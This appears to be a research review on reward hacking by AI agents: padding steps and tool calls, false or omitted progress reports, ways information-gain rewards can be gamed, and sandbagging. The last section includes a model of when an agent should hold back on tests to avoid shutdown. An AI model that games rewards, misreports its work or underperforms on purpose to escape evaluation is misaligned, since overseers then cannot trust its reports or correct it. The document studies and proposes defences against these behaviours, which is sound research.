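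When training adds up the scores for each step, repeating correct steps increases the reward. If each correct step scores 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and restating every step once doubles that to 9.0 without changing the answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues describe three remedies. The first limits how much high scores can accumulate. The second rewards the change in score between neighbouring steps, so a restatement with the same score adds nothing. The third gives most weight to the worst step, which adding a good step can't improve. However, the third remedy could encourage solutions that are too short, because each additional step might score low.

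Agents can pad with tool calls as well. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with a reward for completing each stage of a plan, in addition to the reward for solving the task. A language model judges some of the stage conditions. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent could mislead the judge into approving by running the same test several times. Wang and colleagues give this example to illustrate the risk, but the padding they observed consisted of commands that only print text, and of repeated read-only or placeholder commands.

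The paper's remedy is a program that checks every tool call for such patterns. A flagged call gets a reward of −1, and any other call gets 0. The check never gives a positive reward, because an agent could then inflate its score by making more calls that pass.

In a successful run, each step of a completed stage earns 1.5, or −1 if it is flagged. In a failed run, a step of a completed stage earns −0.8, or −1 if flagged. If both the stage and the run fail, the step earns −1.2 whether or not it is flagged. Flagging therefore reduces the reward for padding most in the completed stages of successful runs. These rewards apply only to tasks on which all of the agent's attempts fail or at least 75% succeed. On other tasks, the reward depends only on the outcome.

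Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 30 rounds with and without the penalty. Without it, the flagged repeats became 66.8% more common than before training, while the version with the penalty produced almost none. The version without the penalty also made 18.7% more tool calls, yet solved fewer SWE-bench Verified software tasks (49.4% versus 56.0%). An agent could still escape the check by padding its run with commands that differ slightly each time.

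### Fifty-four claims of improvement

A judge's approval and the agent's own report are the process metrics closest to the result, since both are claims about whether the work succeeded. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) uses the term "progress mirage" for a run in which progress is reported while real results stagnate or get worse.

An agent that ran a consumer web service for six weeks judged each work cycle by whether it had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. Even noticing this stagnation could count as a new analysis.

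In the experiment that followed, an agent edited a website's signup pages to attract more signups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many users would sign up, based on four features: a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no network or file access to the simulator. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit:

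- **The agent's claim:** the edit stayed if the agent changed the files and gave a reason.
- **A judge:** a stronger model read the complete files, the changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
- **Measured signups:** the edit stayed only if signups rose.

Each of the three arrangements ran three times, with six cycles per run, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the cycles brought none. That share was the same in all three arrangements, so the final results differed mainly because the arrangements kept different edits.

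| Who decided | Edits kept, of 18 | Kept edits that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The judge | 9 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 | 0% (by definition) | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Every arrangement raised signups overall from the starting average of 33.3. In one run that relied on the agent's claims, the first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial. Each addition lowered signups, and the run ended at 91, but the agent's record showed six improvements.

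The agent made the same claim about every edit, so its claims provided 0 bits of information about which edits worked. The judge's verdicts provided very little. Eight of the 18 edits it judged were improvements, so the uncertainty about whether an edit had helped was 0.99 bits. Knowing the verdict reduced this by 0.04 bits, to 0.95. In a sample of 18, verdicts unrelated to the outcome would produce about the same reduction by chance.

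The judge could calculate a page's size, but nothing it read showed how the simulator weighed size against the other features. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23.

Park and Choi also ran a task in which the files showed whether an edit had succeeded. The page had to meet five stated requirements, such as containing an email field and having 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, so its earlier errors came from missing information and not from a general inability to judge edits. When the agent's own claim of success determined whether an edit was accepted, half of the accepted edits still achieved nothing.

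This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per arrangement. The judge accepted only nine edits in the main task, and four of them (44%) lowered signups. If the edits were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 14% to 79%. Park and Choi also widened their definition of a mirage after registering the experiment. The original definition counted only accepted edits that left signups exactly unchanged. By that definition the main task had no mirages, because every useless edit that the agent or judge accepted lowered signups. The wider definition makes more sense. The exact rates also depend on how the simulator weighs each feature.

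Measured signups can also mislead. In one cycle, the agent removed a verification step and signups rose by 7. The judge had rejected the edit because it would only inflate unverified signups. The experiment recorded that rejection as an error, though it may have been the better decision for a real business.

### What agents report about their progress

Agents can report too little progress as well as too much. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated customer service for a telephone company and end each message with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The state of the simulated system determined the correct tag. The table shows how often the tags were correct, ignoring a formatting error in the replies of the two GPT-6-era and GPT-5.6 models listed last.

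| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

Most of the errors understated progress, so an evaluator who checked only for exaggeration would miss them. For the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82–90% of the readable but wrong tags at that stage named an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task complete too soon. GPT-6 Astra's wrong tags after completion also named earlier stages.

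Reports of completion can also rise when the task has not advanced. In a set of scripted tasks, Wang, Wang and Wu took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes because they were made together. The agents may have understood "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

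False claims also appear in final reports. In 39 sessions of *CausalGame*, agents declared success for designs whose measured survival was well below the winning threshold. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Neither the money spent nor the write-up was a good guide to what the models had discovered.

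An agent's report can also mislead by omission. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Without that information, a reader can't tell a failed attempt to open a file from a successful check. The new models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

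### Error, habit or intent

A false report may be an honest error, where the agent reports what it believes but the belief is wrong. It may be a habit the model learned because training rewarded similar behaviour. Or the agent may intend to mislead, which requires that it represents the truth and says something else for the effect on the reader. A habit can exist with or without this intent, and any of these causes can produce the same sentence in a transcript.

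Honest error is enough to explain the agent's claims in the main task of the progress-mirage experiment. The agent made each claim before seeing how its new edit affected signups, so the claim was a forecast about an edit meant to help. Even when measured signups were decisive, the agent learned the result only after the verdict. Its claims in the task with visible requirements are harder to excuse because it could have checked, but failing to check isn't evidence of deceit. The experiment also didn't vary the agent's training, so it can't show whether the agent had learned to claim success.

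In *Push Your Agent*, many duplicates probably occurred because agents lost track of what they had already done. When GPT-4.1 in LangGraph received a record of its past actions, its duplicate rate fell from more than two thirds to under 1%. Wang, Wang and Wu measured only behaviour and did not identify an internal cause for the wrong progress tags. Deliberate exaggeration is unlikely to explain most of those errors, because most of them understated progress.

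*Lean4AgenticRL* provides the best evidence of a trained habit, because its comparison changed only the penalty. Useless repeats increased during training without the penalty and almost disappeared with it. This shows that the rewards shaped the behaviour, but a model can learn such a habit without representing the judge as someone to deceive. The same applies to the unnecessary steps that Liu, Xu and colleagues describe as exploiting the reward model.

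None of these studies shows that the agents intended to mislead. Epoch AI found a mismatch between write-ups and results, which could come from misreading the data or from a learned style of confident reporting. Chen, Chen and colleagues list the 39 false declarations of success among "hacking behaviors", but the declarations alone don't show what the agents believed. The effect of OpenAI's additional instructions suggests that the models could often report an obstacle when told to, so inability doesn't fully explain the omissions. It is unclear whether the models left obstacles out deliberately or didn't consider them worth mentioning.

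A test for intent would need separate evidence of what the agent believed. An evaluator could remove a file that the agent needs, then compare the agent's summary with its answer to a direct question about what went wrong. If the agent mentions the missing file in its answer but not in its summary, it had the information available. The evaluator could then change only how the agent expects the reader to respond, for example by telling it in some runs that the reader will reject incomplete work and in others that the reader will accept it. If the agent omits the problem mainly when it expects rejection, that would be evidence of intent, although training that rewarded omissions in similar situations could produce the same pattern.

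## Can a reward for information itself be gamed?

Agents can raise step counts and win a judge's approval without learning anything, so some developers now train agents with a reward for information gain. This makes some kinds of padding useless, but an agent can still game the reward. How easily depends on whether the reward tracks the agent's next action, its certainty, or the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

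### Why reward single steps?

The simplest way to train an agent is to score only its final result. Suppose an agent asks a user twelve questions, learns what it needs from the third, and then fails because it misspells a tool's argument. It scores zero, which doesn't distinguish the third question from the other eleven.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often, early in training, all five attempts in a group scored the same. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 31% of groups on ColBench (programming with a simulated user), 38% on UserGym (eight simulated environments) and 76% on τ²-Bench (customer service).

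### Rewarding a change in the next action

InfoPO, the method in that paper, adds a reward for each step. A probe earns credit if its result changes what the agent does next. The system takes the action that actually followed the probe and calculates its probability twice, once with the observation in the history and once with the words "No information found." in its place. If the next action consists of L tokens y₁ to y_L, the reward is

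r = (1/L) Σ [ log π(yₖ | h, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yₖ | h, ∅, earlier tokens) ]

Here π is the model, h is the history before the observation o, and ∅ is the placeholder. If the next action is a single token that has an 80% probability after the real observation and a 10% probability after the placeholder, the reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The calculation needs no new runs, but it makes training take about 1.6 times as long.

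Kong and colleagues connect InfoPO's reward to mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reward corresponds to the mutual information between an observation and the agent's next action, whereas expected information gain (EIG) is the mutual information between an observation and the target.

The proof of this result replaces the fixed placeholder used in training with an average over all the observations the agent might have received, and it doesn't divide the reward by the action's length. With a fixed placeholder and no division by length, the average reward is the mutual information plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's average behaviour from its behaviour after the placeholder. A tool that always returns the same page provides no information, but calling it still earns a reward if the agent acts differently after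 that page than after "No information found." Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward stayed between 0.193 and 0.220, so the wording has little effect, but none of the four removes the divergence term.

A second proof gives the minimum information an agent needs to succeed. Suppose a user has one of M equally likely intentions, and the agent must identify the right one with an error rate of at most δ. In the form that the proof uses, the rewards must add up to at least

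log M − h(δ) − δ · log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. To find the faulty module among eight at least 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits.

An agent can far exceed this minimum and still fail. Suppose it flips a coin, opens file A after heads and file B after tails, and then flips again. Each flip determines the next action, so each earns 1 bit, and the agent can continue forever without learning where the bug is.

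In the experiments, the reward usually went to useful actions. On τ²-Bench it averaged 0.380 for useful actions and 0.017 for meaningless ones, such as repeated tool calls and empty messages. But agents learned little when the information reward was their only reward. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over 13 measures was 0.267 before training, 0.312 after training on the information reward alone, and 0.455 with the full method, which also rewards good outcomes. The corresponding averages for Qwen3-4B were 0.326, 0.319 and 0.481.

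### Broad questions and long replies

A long reply can change an agent's next action in many ways, so an agent might learn to ask "Could you tell me more?" instead of asking for the order number it needs. InfoPO counters this with a gate, which multiplies the information reward by

1 / (1 + e^(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome scores within a group of attempts, and T is a constant. When every attempt has the same outcome, the gate is at its maximum of 0.5. As outcomes differ more, the gate falls and the outcome has more influence on training.

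Kong and colleagues tested the gate by comparing targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail the task requires, with generic ones. They focused on the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
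| Average reward, generic questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of reward with response length | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Turns per task | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, conversations became 30% longer, and responses grew by about a third. So agents drift towards generic questions when nothing restrains the information reward. The gate never exceeds 0.5, so part of its benefit may come simply from lowering the weight on information. The test also covers only one kind of gaming. A request for a customer number that the agent could have looked up itself would count as targeted, so the test would miss it.

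Another weakness of the gate is that it is fully open whenever a group's outcomes are identical, even if every attempt succeeds. An agent that has mastered a task therefore gets the largest information reward when no difference in outcome is left to discourage unnecessary questions. The gate's strength also varies between benchmarks. On UserGym and ColBench, T is 0.5, so if outcomes range from 0 to 1, the gate never falls below roughly a quarter. On τ²-Bench, T is 0.05, and the gate is almost closed once one attempt in five succeeds.

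### Rewards tied to the correct answer

An agent gains nothing from reacting to coin flips if the reward measures its probability of the correct answer. IGPO, a 2025 method for training search agents, rewards each turn by how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer, according to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026). If that probability goes from 10% to 40%, stays at 40% and then rises to 90%, the three turns earn 30, 0 and 50 points. IG-Search's comparison with random documents follows the same principle.

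In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) started from a reward for reducing entropy but did not train on it, because a model could also earn it by becoming confident in a wrong answer. Their system, InfoReasoner, has the model write several answers with the retrieved documents and several without them, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The reward is how much the documents raise the log-probability of the group containing the correct answer. Training adds this reward, averaged over the run's searches and multiplied by a weight, to a score for the final answer. The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks.

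| Weight on information | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that weighting information too heavily does harm, since accuracy falls once the weight exceeds 0.6. But a weight of 1.0 still did better than 0.4, and every positive weight did better than none. Each weight has only one result, so some of these differences may be due to chance. InfoPO also supports the conclusion, since it performed steadily at weights between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0.

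InfoReasoner's reward compares every search with having no evidence, so a search that returns a document the agent already has can earn full credit again. Suppose two searches gain 1 bit and 3 bits, for an average of 2. Repeating the second raises the average to 2.33. The repeat would score zero if the reward instead compared each search with the agent's belief just before it.

Li, Wu and Meng's CIGAsk method trains models to ask users for clarification. Like IGPO, it rewards a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable. But a separate, frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities, so training can't change the scorer. The model also gains a bonus of 0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask then or asks when the request is clear.

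Li, Wu and Meng tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew what each question meant. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

| Version | F1, all questions | F1, where the model asked | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information reward and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
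| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Information reward only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Both, but the model in training is the scorer | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |

The bonus mainly determined how often the model asked questions, and the information reward made those questions more useful. In one example, a table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", got the same question back in different words, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

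When the model in training scored its own questions, it did worse than with no information reward. This looks more like an unstable training signal than successful gaming. If the model had learned to inflate its own reward, the reward should have climbed, but its average went only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with a frozen scorer. Each version had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

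Even a reward tied to the correct answer can be gamed if the simulated user reveals too much. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent, and rewarded it when the reply made the customer's true goal more probable. If the simulated customer revealed the goal in response to any question, the model tended to ask generic ones. Generic questions really are informative with such a customer, so the fault lies in the simulation rather than the reward formula. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated customer who reveals details only when a question is specific and relevant.

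In this system, not asking earns a reward of zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. When the reward was instead based on a language model's judgment of question quality, the success rate was 13.2%. The test set had only 165 tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks.

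### Which rewards can padding raise?

Rewards also differ in how they add up over a run. Let Hₜ be the entropy of the agent's belief after step t. If each step earns the fall in entropy, the total for T steps is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum "telescopes" to the difference between the first and last values. A step that leaves the belief unchanged therefore adds nothing, and neither does a detour that returns to an earlier belief. IGPO's reward also telescopes. In the example, the 30, 0 and 50 points add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

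This protection disappears if the reward ignores losses or counts them as gains. Suppose an agent is choosing between two modules, and its belief in the first goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, rises back to 1 and falls to 0.47 again.

| Step | Change in entropy counted as a gain or loss | Gains only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
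| 90% → 50% | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 50% → 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Total | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

The agent ends the run knowing no more than it did after the first step. Yet rewarding only gains gives it twice the reward it would have received by stopping there, and rewarding absolute changes gives it three times as much. Every further swing raises both totals.

Discounting later rewards, as many training algorithms do, also lets an agent game the reward slightly. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, an agent whose confidence goes from 50% to 90% and back earns 0.53 − (0.9 × 0.53), or 0.05 bits, although it has learned nothing.

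A reward for absolute changes in probability can mislead even when the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with sixteen equally likely possibilities, which four yes-or-no facts would distinguish. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The first option gains 4 bits of information and the second gains 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the sixteen probabilities, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total. An agent with this reward will choose to learn less because it earns more by spreading the learning over several steps.

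Adding up Kullback-Leibler divergences doesn't have this problem if the agent's beliefs are well calibrated. Since the expected divergence of each step equals its EIG, the agent can't raise its average total by planning to move its beliefs back and forth.

### What a telescoping reward leaves open

A telescoping total depends only on the first and last beliefs, so an agent can't increase it by taking extra steps but can still increase it by distorting either belief. The total is also no better than the evaluator's choice of target. If the target is who wrote a module, the agent earns full credit for learning that, whether or not it is useful.

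If the reward relies on beliefs that the agent reports, the easiest way to game it is to claim certainty at the end. An agent that knows nothing about the eight modules can name one at random, say it is certain, and collect the full 3 bits. Rewarding the probability of the correct answer prevents this. An agent that puts 93% on a wrong module and 1% on each of the others lowers the correct module's probability from 12.5% to 1% and loses 3.6 bits.

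Feigned ignorance at the start is harder to prevent. Suppose an agent is already 90% sure of the correct module but reports equal probabilities for all eight. It then runs any test and reports 90%. The log-probability of the correct answer has risen by 2.8 bits, and the test appears to have caused the increase. Using the model's internal probabilities avoids relying on its reports, but if the model being trained is also the scorer, training can change those probabilities.

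Deng and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in the customer's true goal before each question. This confidence varied slightly during training but showed no sustained fall, so the model did not learn to appear ignorant. Their method creates little incentive for this because training compares several questions the model could ask at the same point, and their shared starting confidence cancels out. A method that compares whole runs with different starting beliefs would lack this protection unless the evaluator fixed the starting belief or used a frozen model to calculate it.

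### An endless supply of randomness

The entropy of a belief over eight modules can fall by at most 3 bits, which limits the reward an agent can earn. The limit disappears if the agent can add new targets. For example, each coin it flips creates 1 bit of uncertainty, and the agent earns reward for removing it by looking at the coin.

Rewards for exploration often have no fixed target. Researchers designed them to encourage agents to investigate an environment when there is no other goal, for example by rewarding surprising observations. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how agents rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a source of noise. Another common reward, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions influence what it can later observe. Belikov shows that an agent with a notebook could maximise a version of empowerment by writing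 random symbols, because the notebook preserves a record of every choice.

In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues proved that several standard rewards can favour the less informative of two choices, even if the agent maximises them perfectly. Their example is a machine with a display and an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, which shows random combinations of digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

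Inspection is more informative in Blackwell's sense. An agent that inspected could imitate everything an agent in play mode would see, by generating random digits and colours itself. An agent in play mode can't reproduce the answer about the alarm, because silence up to any given moment is consistent with a later ring. Even so, these three rewards favour play:

- **Novelty:** a bonus for observations that the agent has rarely seen favours play in every run of at least 64 steps.
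- **Surprise:** each look at the display is worth about 1 bit, because the colour is always unpredictable.
- **Empowerment:** the agent's buttons affect the display only while it is on.

Over any fixed number of steps, information gain about the alarm favours inspection. Belikov writes that all information-based rewards can get an agent stuck on a rewarding but pointless activity, but this example shows that a fixed target can prevent this.

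A fixed target doesn't make the agent hurry, though. With no time limit or discount on the reward, both choices earn the same average total of 2 bits, because an agent that listens long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring. The early answer is worth more only if there is a deadline or a discount.

Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, each with some initial probability, and the reward is the total change in a strictly convex function of the agent's belief. Strictly convex functions, such as negative entropy, have graphs that curve upwards like a bowl. If one way of acting is more informative than another by Viteri and colleagues' definition, this reward always gives it a higher score.

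### Paying for accurate forecasts

Convex functions also appear if the evaluator rewards the agent for an accurate final forecast instead of for changes in belief. A scoring rule sets the reward based on the forecast and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if the agent can't increase its expected reward by misreporting its belief, which removes the incentive to claim false certainty.

Let G(b) be the expected payment of an agent that has belief b and reports it honestly. Every proper rule has a convex G, a result that Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, trace to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. If a signal y turns the belief b into b_y, the signal raises the expected payment by

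Gain = Σ p(y) · G(b_y) − G(b)

The gain is the average of G at the posterior minus G at the prior. It is never negative, because G is convex and the posteriors average to the prior.

The two main measures of a probe's worth are special cases of this gain. If the payment is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome, G is the negative entropy and the gain is the EIG. If the agent's report selects one of two actions and the payment is the payoff of that action, G is the value of the best action and the gain is the value of information (VOI). EIG and VOI therefore differ only in the shape of G. With the logarithmic payment, G curves everywhere, so any signal that can change the belief has a positive gain. With two actions, G consists of two straight lines that meet at a point, so a signal has a positive gain only if it can move the belief across that point.

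A rule's shape affects how strongly it encourages effort. Suppose an agent must forecast whether a patch is safe. It starts at 50% and can run a test that is right 80% of the time, which would move its belief to 80% or 20%. Both rules in the table give rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rule | G for a belief p that the patch is safe | After the test | Without the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − p(1 − p) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
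| V-shaped | the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The quadratic rule gives a reward of 1 minus the square of the forecast's error, so an agent that does no work and answers 50% receives 0.75. The V-shaped rule gives 1 if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. If running the test reduces the agent's reward by 0.10, it is worth running under the V-shaped rule but not under the quadratic one. The logarithmic rule can't be scaled between 0 and 1 unless the evaluator limits the allowed forecasts, because its penalty is unlimited. If forecasts must lie between 1% and 99%, the gain from running the test is only 0.04.

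Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that the V-shaped rule gives the strongest possible incentive for a single quantity if the point of the V is at the prior. To design it, an evaluator needs to know only the average starting belief. If a patch is initially 80% likely to be safe, the rule could give a reward of 1 for correctly forecasting "unsafe" and 0.25 for correctly forecasting "safe". Without a test, either forecast has an expected reward of 0.20. Even a test that is right only 55% of the time adds 0.02 to that. The same test would add nothing if the point of the V were at 50%.

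With several facts to forecast, averaging the scores can leave an agent almost no incentive to investigate. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts, each initially at 50%, and an investigation has a 10% chance of revealing each one. If every fact is scored with the V-shaped rule and the scores are averaged, the expected gain from investigating is 0.05. If the agent is instead scored on one fact, which it chooses after investigating, the expected gain is 0.33, because it has a 65% chance of learning at least one fact. Li, Hartline and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, which they developed partly for grading students' reviews of one another's work. However, once the agent has established one fact, learning the other nine doesn't raise its score.

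Rewarding forecasts requires an outcome that someone can check. A bug's location becomes clear once a fix works, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was promising. The agent also must not be able to change the outcome, or it could forecast that a test will fail and then break the code.

The agent must also respond to the reward. A language model usually receives it during training, so it has an effect only if some attempts include the probe and others don't. The training algorithm GRPO usually divides scores by their standard deviation within the group, which removes much of the difference between the two rules. If half of the attempts run the 80% test, they score 0.63 standard deviations higher than the rest under the V-shaped rule and 0.51 under the quadratic rule. The V-shaped rule's larger gain matters more if the reward also subtracts a fixed amount for every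 probe.

Rewarding the final forecast still doesn't show which step helped. An evaluator can instead score the forecast after every step and reward the change in score. With the logarithmic rule, this is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, which CIGAsk calculates for each question. The changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent gains nothing from idle steps, or from feigning ignorance if the evaluator sets the starting forecast. But like IG-Search's measure, this reward can undervalue a passage that only tells the agent what to search for next.

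## Can uninformative probing show that an agent is holding back?

Suppose an agent has to find a bug in one of eight modules. It reads the same two files several times, runs a test that would pass wherever the bug was, and reports that it can't find the cause. It has gained almost no information. It may have done its best, or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The difference matters most in safety testing, where people may take a low score on a dangerous task as a sign that a model is safe to release.

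### Four explanations for one trajectory

Poor probing has at least three innocent explanations. The agent may lack the skill to choose good probes or interpret their results. It may misjudge what matters and competently investigate the wrong unknown. Or the environment may contain no useful information, for example because the relevant log is missing. An evaluator can rarely distinguish these causes from sandbagging using a single trajectory, but can change the conditions and compare the results.

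| Cause | The agent receives the missing fact | Only the consequences of a high score change | The task becomes easier | What it learned compared with what it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Succeeds if finding the fact was the only difficulty | No systematic change | Improves | Tries to use its findings but may misread them |
| Wrong idea of what matters | Improves once it knows the fact is relevant | No systematic change | Improves only if the change points to the right unknown | Uses irrelevant findings |
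| Uninformative environment | Succeeds | No systematic change | Improves only if the information becomes available | Has nothing relevant to use |
| Sandbagging | May still fail | Does better when a high score brings no penalty | May fail problems that a weak agent would solve | May find the fact and not act on it |

None of these comparisons can show on its own that an agent is holding back. In Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol planned well once it had every fact, so its trouble was in gathering them. That result doesn't explain why it asked the wrong questions. Counterfactual replay can show that an agent ignored what it found, but honest agents often do that too.

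The evaluator should also check that the answers came from the agent being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations of Claude Fable 5 in which safeguards intercepted some prompts. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the same prompts produced refusals, which the paper notes could be scored as failures.

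### Changing the stakes and the difficulty

The value of information (VOI) falls when less depends on the answer, so even an honest agent should probe less. A useful test therefore keeps the value of solving the task fixed and changes only what a high score would mean for the model.

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, made this comparison with Kimi K2.6, which they had prompted to pursue and conceal a goal. The model answered data-analysis questions either on their own or with a note saying that they stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi never held back on the questions without the note, but did so on 43% of those with it.

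In many of the other cases, the model's reasoning showed that it doubted the note. Haroen and colleagues then trained it on invented documents that supported the note's claim. The share rose to 96%, but the model still never held back on the plain questions, so a general loss of ability can't explain the change.

This experiment shows that changed stakes can expose an agent with a known motive to hold back, but not how often agents have such a motive. Before building their test models, the researchers looked for natural cases of models hiding bad behaviour from evaluators, and none of 13 open-weight models did so reliably. A model may also show no change because it doesn't believe the new stakes.

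Making the task easier can help show whether an agent is holding back, because a weak agent should fail mostly on hard problems. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak model with a stronger one trained to score lower. The two had about the same overall accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but the weak model solved 15% of the hardest third and the stronger model solved 41%. The stronger model must therefore have failed more of the easier questions.

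With tool calls, however, the lowered model's results resembled the weak model's in both difficulty and type of error. Searches and test runs are also tool calls, so this check may fail when used to evaluate probing. The tool-call finding comes from one model family and one training run.

### When a low score is the best strategy

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, show mathematically when holding back is the best choice for an agent with dangerous aims. The agent takes 50 tests and earns 0 to 90 points on each, with more points for more dangerous answers. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses its points. If its total stays below the limit, it can act unsupervised for T′ more steps, and it always uses them to take its favourite action, which earns μ points on average.

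During the tests, the value of the agent's best strategy is

V = expected points from the remaining tests + P(staying below the limit) · T′ · μ

where the first term includes the possible loss from a shutdown. In the paper's example, μ is 78.4. If T′ is 100, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 100 × 78.4, or 78.4 points. That equals the average reward for using the favourite action once, so the agent has good reason to give up points during the tests.

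In simulations with a limit of 1,000 points, the best strategy was to take the most dangerous action in roughly the first five to ten tests and then mix in weaker ones. With a limit of 200, the agent turned to the weakest action sooner, which earns only 2.4 points on average.

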